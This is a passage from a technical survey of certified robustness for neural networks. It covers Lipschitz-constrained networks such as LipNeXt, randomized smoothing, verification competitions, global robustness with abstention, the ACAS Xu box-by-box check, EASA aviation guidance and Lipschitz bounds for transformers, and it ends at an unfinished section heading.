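Parameterization removes that doubt by ensuring that every matrix the network uses satisfies the constraint. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix $\theta$, and the layer applies a transformed version of it, for example $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which is always orthogonal. For a 2 by 2 matrix, this is a rotation whose angle is the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of $\theta$. The transformation has to run for every layer at every training step. It takes more computation for convolutions, and several methods need a Fourier transform in each layer.

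In manifold optimization, the weights start out orthogonal and each update multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix, in effect a small rotation. Computing the rotation exactly is slow, so *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) approximates it with the first few terms of a series. This is accurate enough because large networks train with small learning rates, which keep the rotations tiny. The errors still accumulate, so the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

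### Training for larger margins

A network with constant 1 can still have margins close to zero, which makes its certificates valid but useless. Certifying a radius of 36/255, a common test value when pixel values run from 0 to 1, requires a margin of 0.2, and a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41. Training can enlarge an unconstrained network's margins by scaling up its weights, but a fixed constant prevents this, so training has to move the class boundaries away from the examples instead.

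The simplest suitable loss is $\max(0,\ \sqrt2Lr-M)$, where $M$ is the correct class's lead over the runner-up. It is zero once the example is classified correctly and certified at the target radius $r$. A more common choice subtracts $\sqrt2Lr$ from the correct class's score before computing the usual cross-entropy loss, so the correct class needs a lead of that size to tie with the runner-up. The GloRo method adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's plus $\sqrt2Lr$. A prediction has a certificate at radius $r$ exactly when "abstain" doesn't have the highest score.

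All of these require choosing a target radius before training starts, and a network trained for a large radius tends to classify fewer images correctly. More training data improves certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5%, and many developers now add images produced by a diffusion model (a type of image generator).

### LipNeXt on ImageNet

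Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 have long done poorly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most have had no more than 32 million parameters, while LipNeXt has up to two billion. Its design relies on a theorem by Hu and colleagues about convolutions that act on one channel at a time and wrap around at the image's edges. Such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position, undoes the mixing, applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some channels. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowers accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the blocks then cannot combine information from different parts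 of the image.

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for two radii. The model for radius 36/255 classifies 57.0% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2%. For radius 1, the figures are 41.0% and 22.4%.

This is a clear advance at radius 1 over LiResNet, an earlier design that reached 14.2%, but the gain at 36/255 is less clear. Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 3 points, which fits a comparison with a version of BRONet (86 million parameters) trained without generated images. With generated images, BRONet reached 40.7%, half a point below a LipNeXt model 23 times its size. LipNeXt's ImageNet models did not use generated images, so they may have room to improve.

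### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate for any classifier, however large its Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent class. This procedure defines a new, smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original classifier returns class $A$ on a noisy copy of $x$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any original classifier, $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. To see where $1/\sigma$ comes from, suppose the class boundary is flat and lies at distance $d$ from $x$. A noisy copy crosses the boundary when the noise component towards the boundary exceeds $d$, so $p=\Phi(d/\sigma)$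 and $\Phi^{-1}(p)=d/\sigma$. Moving $x$ towards the boundary by 1 lowers this value by $1/\sigma$, and a theorem guarantees that no other boundary makes it fall faster.

The radius follows in one step. Class $A$ is certain to win the vote while $p$ is above one half, which means while $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is above zero. It falls by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, so the vote cannot change within

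$$r(x)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x)).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a class predicted for 90% of the noisy copies has a radius of 0.64, and a radius of 1 requires 97.7%. If the runner-up's probability $p_B$ is also known, the radius becomes $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, which is at least as large as the radius computed from $p_A$ alone.

The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can compute $p(x)$ exactly for a large network. In its experiments, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) classifies 10,000 noisy copies of the input and derives a lower bound on $p(x)$ that holds with 99.9% probability. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, that bound is 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.2\sigma$. A hundred times as many copies would raise this limit only to about $4.4\sigma$.

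Hu and colleagues argue that even a failure rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more copies. The second claim seems overstated, because demanding a failure probability of one in a million with the same 10,000 copies lowers the maximum radius only from about $3.2\sigma$ to $3.0\sigma$. They also object to the running time, which is a more serious problem. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds on one graphics processor to certify a single image by the standard method. Researchers therefore often test on small samples. The study *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 ImageNet images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points.

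With $\sigma=0.5$, the noise typically shifts a pixel value by roughly half its full range, and an ordinary classifier performs badly on such images. Current methods first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model. Sun and colleagues tested one such method, by Carlini and colleagues, that combines a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier. They also tested their own method, in which a separate smoothed network chooses the noise level for each image. Its certificate covers only input changes small enough that both the chosen noise level and the predicted class provably stay the same.

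| ImageNet classifier | Correct | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| LipNeXt, trained for 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | at least 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 56.0% | at least 47.8% | 37.4% |
| Smoothing, noise chosen per image | 74.0% | at least 60.6% | 48.0% |

The "at least" figures are the certified accuracies at radius 0.5, which are lower bounds for smaller radii because certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows. For smoothing, "correct" means certified at radius 0, so it excludes images on which the vote was too close to certify a class.

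At radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt, and a single fixed noise level does better than the adaptive method. Smoothing's lead over LipNeXt may come partly from training data, because smoothing can use a classifier already trained on large collections of images, while LipNeXt has to satisfy its constraint from the start of training. However, LipNeXt needs only one run of the network to certify a prediction, while smoothing needs thousands, and LipNeXt's guarantee has no probability of failure.

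### Verifiers for single inputs

Verifiers analyze a trained network without changing it. Most start with an attack, since a counterexample rules out a certificate. If the attack fails, the verifier bounds the outputs that the network can produce for inputs within the stated distance of the original and checks whether the predicted class always scores highest.

Suppose a network has one input, and its margin is

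$$m(x)=1.5+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1).$$

The task is to prove that the margin stays positive for all inputs between −1 and 1. The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. The first ReLU is at least 0 and the second is at most 2, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, too low to prove that it stays positive. The bound is loose because the two extremes occur at different inputs.

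A relaxation keeps track of how the neurons depend on the input. Over this range the second neuron is always on and equals $x+1$. The first may be on or off, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always at least $x/2$. Substituting both gives $m(x)\ge 1.5+x-(x+1)=0.5$, so the prediction is stable. The slope of $\tfrac12$ matters, since slopes of 0 and 1 are also valid but both give −0.5 again. Modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically. If no slope is good enough to prove stability, they split neurons that could be on or off into separate cases, as Shi and colleagues' program does, until they find a proof or run out of time.

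A Lipschitz certificate for the same network would be weaker. The margin is 0.5 at zero and changes at a rate of 1 between −1 and 1, so even the tightest Lipschitz bound guarantees stability only within a distance of 0.5. The verifier certifies twice that distance because it also uses the direction of change, and here the margin grows on both sides of zero.

An annual competition tracks progress on such programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

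The 94% success rate is due in large part to small networks. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems on residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which classify small photographs into 100 classes. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images that a simpler method could verify. The competition's largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 problems, and in some of those only one pixel can change.

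Verifiers work best on networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen trained six for the competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These tests use the l-infinity norm, so every pixel value may change by up to the stated amount. One seven-layer CIFAR-10 network is correct on 83.5% of the images and certified on 66.0% for changes up to 2/255, with 6.6% unresolved. A wider version is correct on 85.4% and certified on 60.3%, with 14.3% unresolved. If all the unresolved predictions were stable, the totals would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so these results don't show which network is more robust. For changes up to 8/255, a network of the narrower design is correct on 57.2% and certified on 35.5%.

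### What the radii mean in pixels

An ImageNet classifier such as VGG16 typically receives a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values. An l2 change of 1, spread evenly, moves each value by 1/388 of its range, because 388 is the square root of 150,528. That is about two thirds of one grey level out of 255. A change of 36/255, spread the same way, moves each value by less than a tenth of a level.

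Image files usually store whole grey levels, so a more realistic change alters only some values. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change 43% of the values by one level each, or every value in a 10 by 10 pixel patch by nearly 15 levels. Within 36/255, the attacker can change fewer than 1% of the values by one level each, or a single value by 36 levels. The same radius allows a larger change per value on smaller images. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 36/255 is about two thirds of a level per value, as much as a radius of 1 on ImageNet.

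Changes to the whole picture quickly exceed these limits. Brightening every value of a 224 by 224 picture by one grey level is an l2 change of 1.5, which is outside the radius of 1, and brightening it by ten levels is a change of 15. L-infinity certificates suit such changes better, and one for 8/255 covers any uniform brightening of up to eight levels. Physical movement is even harder to cover. A competition benchmark on indoor robot cameras includes every image whose pixel values stay within the range that a small camera movement produces, and the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

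## Stability over a whole operating domain

An operator needs a guarantee that covers the system's operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is designed to work. Nearly every input the system receives there will be new, and the certificates from testing were computed for other inputs.

### Why certificates at test inputs do not add up

Certified accuracy is an average over a sample. For the CIFAR-10 network with 66.0% certified accuracy at 2/255 per pixel value, a new photograph from the same distribution has about a 66% chance of being correctly classified and certifiable. The figure doesn't show whether a particular new photograph is one of the 66%.

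Together, the certified regions around the test images occupy less than one part in $10^{5500}$ of the space of all possible pictures of that size. This fraction overstates the problem, because most of that space is visual noise that no camera would record. Even so, a new photograph practically never falls inside a region that is already certified, because two real photographs almost always differ by more than two grey levels in at least one pixel value.

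Each new input therefore needs its own certificate, computed while the system is running. This takes almost no time if the developer already has a global Lipschitz bound, but a verifier that may need 1,000 seconds per image is too slow for an aircraft. Proving a property once for the whole domain, before deployment, would make these runtime certificates unnecessary.

### The obvious global property is impossible

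If any two inputs in a domain can be joined by a continuous path inside it, only a classifier that always returns the same class can be stable over the whole domain, in the natural sense that no two inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other get different classes. This holds however small $\varepsilon$ is. Suppose a stable classifier gave class A to one input and class B to another. A path between them can be divided into steps shorter than $\varepsilon$, and the class cannot change at any step, so the second input would also get class A, which is a contradiction. The thermometer with its threshold at 8 degrees violates the property at the readings 7.99 and 8.01 for any $\varepsilon$ above 0.02 degrees.

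The argument fails if the domain has gaps. In a cold store that is always below 5 degrees or above 12, two readings with different classes are more than 7 degrees apart, so the threshold at 8 satisfies the property for any $\varepsilon$ below 7 degrees. Few real domains have such gaps. For example, daylight fades gradually, and an approaching aircraft passes through every intermediate distance.

### Letting the model abstain

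Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep the property but allow the model to abstain. They call a classifier $\varepsilon$-globally robust if, for any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other, it assigns both the same class or abstains on at least one. A path from class A to class B must then cross a region where the model abstains.

They build such a classifier with GloRo, the training method above that adds an "abstain" class. If $j$ is the predicted class, $y_i$ the score of class $i$ and $K_i$ a Lipschitz bound on that score, the score for "abstain" is

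$$y_\bot=\max_{i\neq j}\,\{\,y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,r\,\}.$$

The model therefore returns a class only if the original network's prediction provably cannot change within $r$.

Setting $r=\varepsilon/2$ makes the new classifier $\varepsilon$-globally robust. If two inputs at most $\varepsilon$ apart got different classes, their midpoint would lie within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, and the original network would have to give it both classes at once.

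Both thermometer scores change by 1 per degree, so with $r=0.5$ the model abstains from 7.5 to 8.5 degrees and answers everywhere else. Any reading it labels "safe" is therefore more than 1 degree from any reading it labels "too warm". This holds for every possible reading, including those from a new distribution, because the proof uses no data. The share of readings that get an answer can still drop from all in winter, at 6.5 degrees, to none in summer, at 7.5. The goods spoil above 7 degrees, so abstaining at 7.5 happens to prevent an error, but at 7.3 the model would wrongly answer "safe".

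A model that always abstains is also globally robust, so a claim of global robustness means little without a figure for how often the model answers correctly. Leino and colleagues report 63% on MNIST at a radius of 1.58. A loose Lipschitz bound also widens the belt of inputs on which the model must abstain. If an engineer could prove only that each thermometer score changes by at most 2 per degree, the model would have to abstain between 7 and 9 degrees. The ten-layer MNIST network, with its bound of 4.5 million, would abstain on practically every input.

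Leino and colleagues therefore include "abstain" during training as an answer that is always wrong, which discourages needlessly steep scores. They also prove that for any finite set of points that local Lipschitz bounds can certify, some classifier certifies the same points with a global bound. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest point in the set, and its score is the distance to the boundary between labels. For the cold store's six training readings, this is the familiar threshold at 8. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network. It also covers only the chosen points, and copying the label of the nearest known picture may work badly on new pictures.

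### Limiting score changes, or exempting a region

Another repair is to ignore the classes and require that the scores of any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other differ by at most some $\delta$. A Lipschitz bound $L$ guarantees this with $\delta=L\varepsilon$. The thermometer satisfies it with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=1$, even across the threshold, since each score changes by only 0.2 between 7.9 and 8.1 degrees although the class changes. The property is useful if the score controls something gradual, such as the power of a cooling unit, but a small change in input can still switch an alarm on or off. Like a margin, $\delta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

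The engineer can also state in advance where the class may change. Suppose the requirement is that readings within 1 degree of each other get the same class unless at least one of them lies between 7.5 and 8.5. The model with its threshold at 8 passes. The model trained without the 10-degree example has its threshold at 10 and fails, because 9.9 and 10.1 get different classes. An abstaining version of that model would be globally robust, since the range where it abstains moves with the threshold, to between 9.5 and 10.5.

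A fixed exemption also tests whether the boundary is in the right place. An engineer who knows that the goods spoil above 7 would exempt 6.5 to 7.5, and then even the original threshold would fail. The method works only if someone knows where the boundary belongs and can describe it in terms of the inputs. That is easy for temperatures, but nobody can list the pixel values of every ambiguous picture.

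### Comparing two copies of a network

A verifier for a single input checks whether one class keeps the highest score within a small region. A global property relates two inputs that can both be anywhere in the domain. Verifiers can handle this by joining two copies of the network, with identical weights, into one larger network. One copy receives $x$ and the other $x'$, with no coordinate differing by more than $\varepsilon$. The verifier then looks for a pair that breaks the property, for example one whose scores differ by more than $\delta$. If it proves that no such pair exists, the property holds over the whole domain.

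For example, two copies of the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ receive inputs between −1 and 1 that differ by at most $\varepsilon=0.1$. Together they have four neurons and so 16 on/off patterns. Only four of these matter, because each copy has one neuron on and one off whenever its input isn't zero. In all four, both copies return their inputs, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1. LipSDP's bound of 2 for this network guarantees only that they differ by at most 0.2.

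The computation needed for the exact comparison grows quickly. A second copy doubles the number of neurons, which squares the number of on/off patterns in the worst case. The large region adds to the computation. Near a single image, a verifier can often show that most neurons stay on or stay off, but over a whole domain many more can switch between the two.

The verifier also has to track how the two copies are linked. For readings from 0 to 20 degrees, the thermometer's "too warm" score ranges from −8 to 12 in each copy. If the verifier bounds the copies separately, it can prove only that the two scores differ by at most 20, even for readings a tenth of a degree apart.

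### Checking a collision-avoidance network box by box

If a network has few inputs, a verifier can instead cut the domain into boxes and check each one. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It was designed around large lookup tables, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce them. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

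MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for the company's MATLAB software, divides the range of each input into 12 equal parts. This gives $12^5$, or 248,832, boxes that together cover the whole domain. Each box is large, spanning about 5,060 feet of distance, 30 degrees of each angle and 92 to 100 feet per second of each speed. For every box, the program computes the advisory at the centre and tries to prove that the network gives that same advisory throughout the box.

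For one of the networks this took 16 seconds. The program succeeded for 88,334 boxes, or 35.5% of the domain, and in all of them the advisory is "clear of conflict". It proved nothing about any box where the network's advisory at the centre is a turn. The percentage is measured by volume, so distant traffic counts far more than close encounters, where the advisory matters most.

The other 160,498 boxes are unproven. Some must contain a boundary between advisories, since the network doesn't return the same advisory everywhere, and no method could certify those. In others the bounds may be too loose, and the results don't distinguish the two cases. Smaller boxes help with both problems. Once the bounds are tight, halving the width of the boxes roughly halves the share of the domain that lies in a box with a boundary, but it multiplies the number of boxes by 32.

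The example also bounds how much the scores can change within a box, and the largest bound is 205,590. MathWorks leaves open whether that is small enough, which depends on the margins between scores. The bound is not yet global, because two nearby inputs can lie in different boxes. MathWorks proposes repeating the check on grids shifted by half a box along every combination of the five inputs, 32 grids in all. Any two inputs that differ by at most half a box width in each coordinate then share a box in at least one grid.

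The published code, however, shifts the grids by a whole box width, so the shifted boxes coincide with boxes of the original grid. The second run, with 6.4 million boxes, therefore checks no new pairs, which is why its largest score change is again 205,590. The first run still supports a weaker bound over the whole domain. If two inputs differ by less than a box width in every coordinate, they lie in the same box or in boxes that share at least a corner, so none of their scores can differ by more than twice 205,590.

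Even a correct run would miss some neighbouring situations. An aircraft directly behind the drone has a direction of either −180 or +180 degrees, which are opposite ends of the input range. The network could change its advisory as the other aircraft crosses directly behind the drone, and no box would contain both sides.

### Why the method does not extend to camera images

Each additional input multiplies the number of boxes by 12. At the speed of the ACAS Xu run, ten inputs would take 46 days and fifteen would take about 32,000 years, while a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs.

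Nobody can write down the operating domain of a camera system as a set of pixel values, and faster computers would not solve that problem. The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities with known limits, but no formula separates the pictures a camera could take from all other arrays of numbers.

Engineers describe an operating domain by its conditions. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, gives a hypothetical example from Airbus of a network that locates a receiving aircraft during aerial refuelling. Its domain includes two aircraft types, flight over sea or desert, and four lighting conditions such as "cloudy morning". Each lighting condition has to supply a quarter of the images in most of the data sets. An engineer can check that every condition is represented, but each condition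 includes an enormous number of possible images, so checking a sample of them doesn't prove that the network is stable over the whole domain. An exhaustive check would be more feasible if a program rendered the images from a few parameters, such as distance and brightness, but the guarantee would then cover only images that the program can produce.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

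In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers of machine-learning systems for evidence on several kinds of stability. The paper is early guidance and not yet binding.

| Objective | What the developer should provide | Evidence that EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between measured error and error in operation | Statistical learning theory, or bounds from a large test set |
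| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | Effects of replaced examples, noise, labelling errors and random starting weights |
| LM-12 | Verification of the trained model's stability over the whole operating domain | Test cases with expected fluctuations such as sensor noise, including edge and corner cases |
| LM-13 | Verification of the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases with snow or fog, inputs from outside the training distribution, and adversarial examples |
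| LM-14 | A check of the LM-04 bounds | Results on the test set |

LM-12 comes closest to a global property, but the evidence EASA describes for it consists of test cases. Even if these are chosen to represent the whole domain, they prove nothing about the inputs in between. Under LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It also asks developers to repeat the stability and robustness checks on the version of the model that runs on the aircraft's hardware, because converting a model can change its behaviour. For now, EASA does not accept systems that continue to learn in operation, so retraining in flight can't invalidate a bound on the approved model.

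The generalisation bounds in LM-04 are a different kind of guarantee. They limit average error, and they hold with a stated probability over the choice of training data. As an example, EASA gives the limit

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

on the gap between training error and expected error. Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures how flexible the family of models is, and $\delta$ is now the probability that the limit fails. For $d$ equal to one million, which is not much for a neural network, getting the limit down to one percentage point takes about 124 billion examples.

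EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks and suggests bounds computed from test data, which don't depend on $d$. By a standard inequality, about 38,000 independent test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 99.9% probability. Both approaches assume that inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the data.

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis tested methods for meeting these objectives. The consortium tried the methods on ACAS Xu, on transcribing air traffic control speech and on finding damage in pictures of aircraft. It agrees that currently verifiable stability properties are mostly local, except in systems with few enough inputs. The box-by-box check of ACAS Xu shows why that exception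 is reasonable.

The MLEAP Consortium considers formal methods suitable for checking the stability of a trained model, at least locally, but not of a training algorithm, which is probably too large for them. It considers statistical testing suitable for both, though no sample can cover all of an input space with many dimensions. It found that some generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, but those for deep networks were inconclusive. The consortium therefore recommends combining methods. This is sensible for finding faults, but local proofs and samples together don't prove stability over the whole domain.

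### Rules and standards since 2025

EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, it published a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which was open for public comment until March 2026 (EASA, 2026). In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

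In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. When nobody is there to take over, abstaining is not enough, and the system needs some other safe action.

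The industry standard for developing aircraft and air traffic systems that use machine learning has a narrower scope. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been drafting it. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It also applies only up to assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, so developers cannot use it for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

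## Transformers and language models

The bounds so far cover networks that apply fixed weights to their inputs. Language models are transformers, whose central component, attention, computes some of its weights from the input. This makes transformers harder to bound. It is also unclear what counts as a small change to text.

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. An attention layer then replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the tokens. The weights come from dot products between the token's own vector and the others. If every token is a single number and $a$ is a learned constant, the output for token $i$ is

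$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}.$$

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their proof considers a token with the value 0, whose dot products are all 0, so all $N$ tokens get equal weight in its output. As the token's value changes, its output changes at a rate of $1/N$ plus a constant multiple of the variance of the token values, which has no upper limit.

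With $a=1$ and three tokens at 0, $s$ and $-s$, the rate is $(1+2s^2)/3$, which is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$. For $s=10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 raises the weight on the token at 10 from 33% to 66%, and the output rises from 0 to 5.8. A linear layer can't do this because its weights don't depend on its input.

Kim and colleagues' alternative, L2 attention, bases the weights on the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, this leaves the tokens at 10 and −10 too far from 0 to receive noticeable weight, and the rate drops from 67 to 1. The layer has a finite constant for any fixed number of tokens, however large the inputs are. In small language models trained with a fixed learning rate, ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while L2 attention trained stably with 18 layers and reached a similar test loss. Dividing each attention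 layer by its proved bound, to bring its constant down to 1, made the models noticeably worse at the same depth.

### Bounded inputs and layer normalization

Ordinary attention does have a finite constant if its inputs are bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for $n$ tokens whose vectors have length at most $R$,

$$L\ \le\ \sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

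Here $A$ is the matrix inside the dot product, $V$ is the matrix applied to the averaged vectors, and their norms are their largest singular values. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens and, for long vectors, with $R^2$. With both matrix norms equal to 1, 100 tokens and $R=15.5$, about the average vector length in one layer that Castin and colleagues examined, the bound is roughly 8,300.

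The growth with $\sqrt n$ comes partly from the choice of norm. Suppose one token attracts nearly all the attention of the others. If that token moves by 1, all $n$ outputs move by about 1, and their combined change has a Euclidean norm of about $\sqrt n$. The same change has a size of only about 1 in a norm that measures the largest change to any single token.

Castin and colleagues also measured local Lipschitz constants on real text of up to 100 tokens. In layers of BERT, an early language model, the constants grew roughly with the fourth root of the text's length $n$, so a text 16 times as long had about twice the constant. For inputs constructed to be difficult, they grew at the $\sqrt n$ rate. In a trained GPT-2, they could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer texts also produced longer token vectors. These measurements don't support a general rule for today's much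 longer contexts.

In practice, layer normalization keeps attention's inputs bounded. It subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned scaling factors and offsets. The limit $R$ then depends on the learned parameters but not on the text.

But the division can make normalization very sensitive to small changes in its input. The vectors (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001) are 0.0028 apart, and normalization turns them into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are 1,000 times as far apart. Most implementations add a small number $\epsilon$ to the variance to limit this effect. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) gives the resulting constant as $|\gamma|/\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the scaling factor. With the common setting of $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, this is 316. A 12-layer transformer with two normalizations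 per layer would have a product bound of about $10^{60}$ even if every other component had a constant of 1.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) describes bounded inputs as a mild assumption, because a language model has only finitely many possible inputs. Bounded inputs guarantee a finite constant, but Kim and colleagues caution that it may be too large to be useful.

### Training a transformer under a fixed bound

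In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) built transformers whose Lipschitz bound holds throughout training. They measure the size of a token vector by its RMS norm, which is the square root of the average of its squared entries. They measure a change to a text by the largest RMS norm of the change in any token's vector.

The design removes layer normalization. In attention, it divides the dot products by the vector dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$, which gives a constant of 1 as long as the input norms are at most 1. Each residual connection averages its input and the block's output, with weights $(N-1)/N$ and $1/N$ for $N$ layers. This average keeps the constant at 1 if the block's own constant is 1, whereas a plain sum could double it at every layer. After every training step, the program brings each weight matrix back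 under a chosen limit.

They tested the design on models with 145 million parameters that predict the next token of internet text:

| Model | Weight limit | Proved bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

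The last model matched the ordinary transformer only after training on four times as much text. Training the modified design without any weight limit failed.

The bound of $10^{264}$ is so large because the proof multiplies the bounds for each layer. In a 12-layer model with a weight limit of 16, a feed-forward block contains two weight matrices and an activation function scaled down by 1.13, so it can amplify a change by up to $16\times16/1.13=227$. Averaging with the input reduces this to $11/12+227/12=19.8$. Twelve such blocks give $4\times10^{15}$, before counting attention. The proved limit on the size of the activations grows at a similar pace. Attention's bound rises steeply with the size of its inputs, so it becomes enormous in later layers.

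On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the last model exceeded 160, so its layers operate far from the worst case that the proof assumes. The usual 32-bit format also represents numbers only from about $10^{-45}$ to $10^{38}$, so no pair of stored inputs could show a rate of change anywhere near the bound of $10^{264}$. The bound therefore measures how loose the proof is. Small activations don't prove that the model is insensitive, though, because a function with small outputs can still be steep. Newhouse and colleagues give no lower estimate of the constant, so the model's actual sensitivity remains unknown.

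The bound of 10 does limit sensitivity, but enforcing it reduced accuracy by almost half. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz designs for transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

### What constrained transformers can represent

The accuracy loss could mean that transformers with a small constant cannot represent the necessary functions. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, study this for a different design. Their attention layer updates a token $x$, given context tokens $y_j$, by subtracting a small multiple of the weighted average:

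$$x\ \mapsto\ x-\eta\sum_j P_j\,A y_j,\qquad P_j\propto e^{x\cdot Ay_j}.$$

Suppose the context consists of the numbers 10 and −10, and $A=1$. At $x=0$, the average changes at a rate of 100. The design limits $\eta$ to at most 2 divided by the largest possible squared length of $Ay$, which gives $2/100=0.02$ here. At that limit, the updated token changes at a rate of $1-0.02\times100=-1$. Farther from 0, the average changes more slowly, and the updated token's rate stays between −1 and 1. The layer therefore has a constant of at most 1 with respect to the token it updates, regardless of context length. It also has a finite constant with respect to the context.

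Furuya and colleagues prove that such networks can approximate, to any accuracy, every function on a bounded domain that returns a single number and satisfies the same two kinds of limit. But a language model returns tens of thousands of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, and the proof doesn't extend to several outputs. It also doesn't show that training finds the right network, and the permitted $\eta$ depends on the range of inputs reaching each layer, which is hard to estimate. The theorem therefore can't explain the accuracy loss that Newhouse and colleagues measured. Their constraint may be too strict, their training may have failed to find a suitable network, or predicting text may require a steeper function.

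### What counts as a small change to a text

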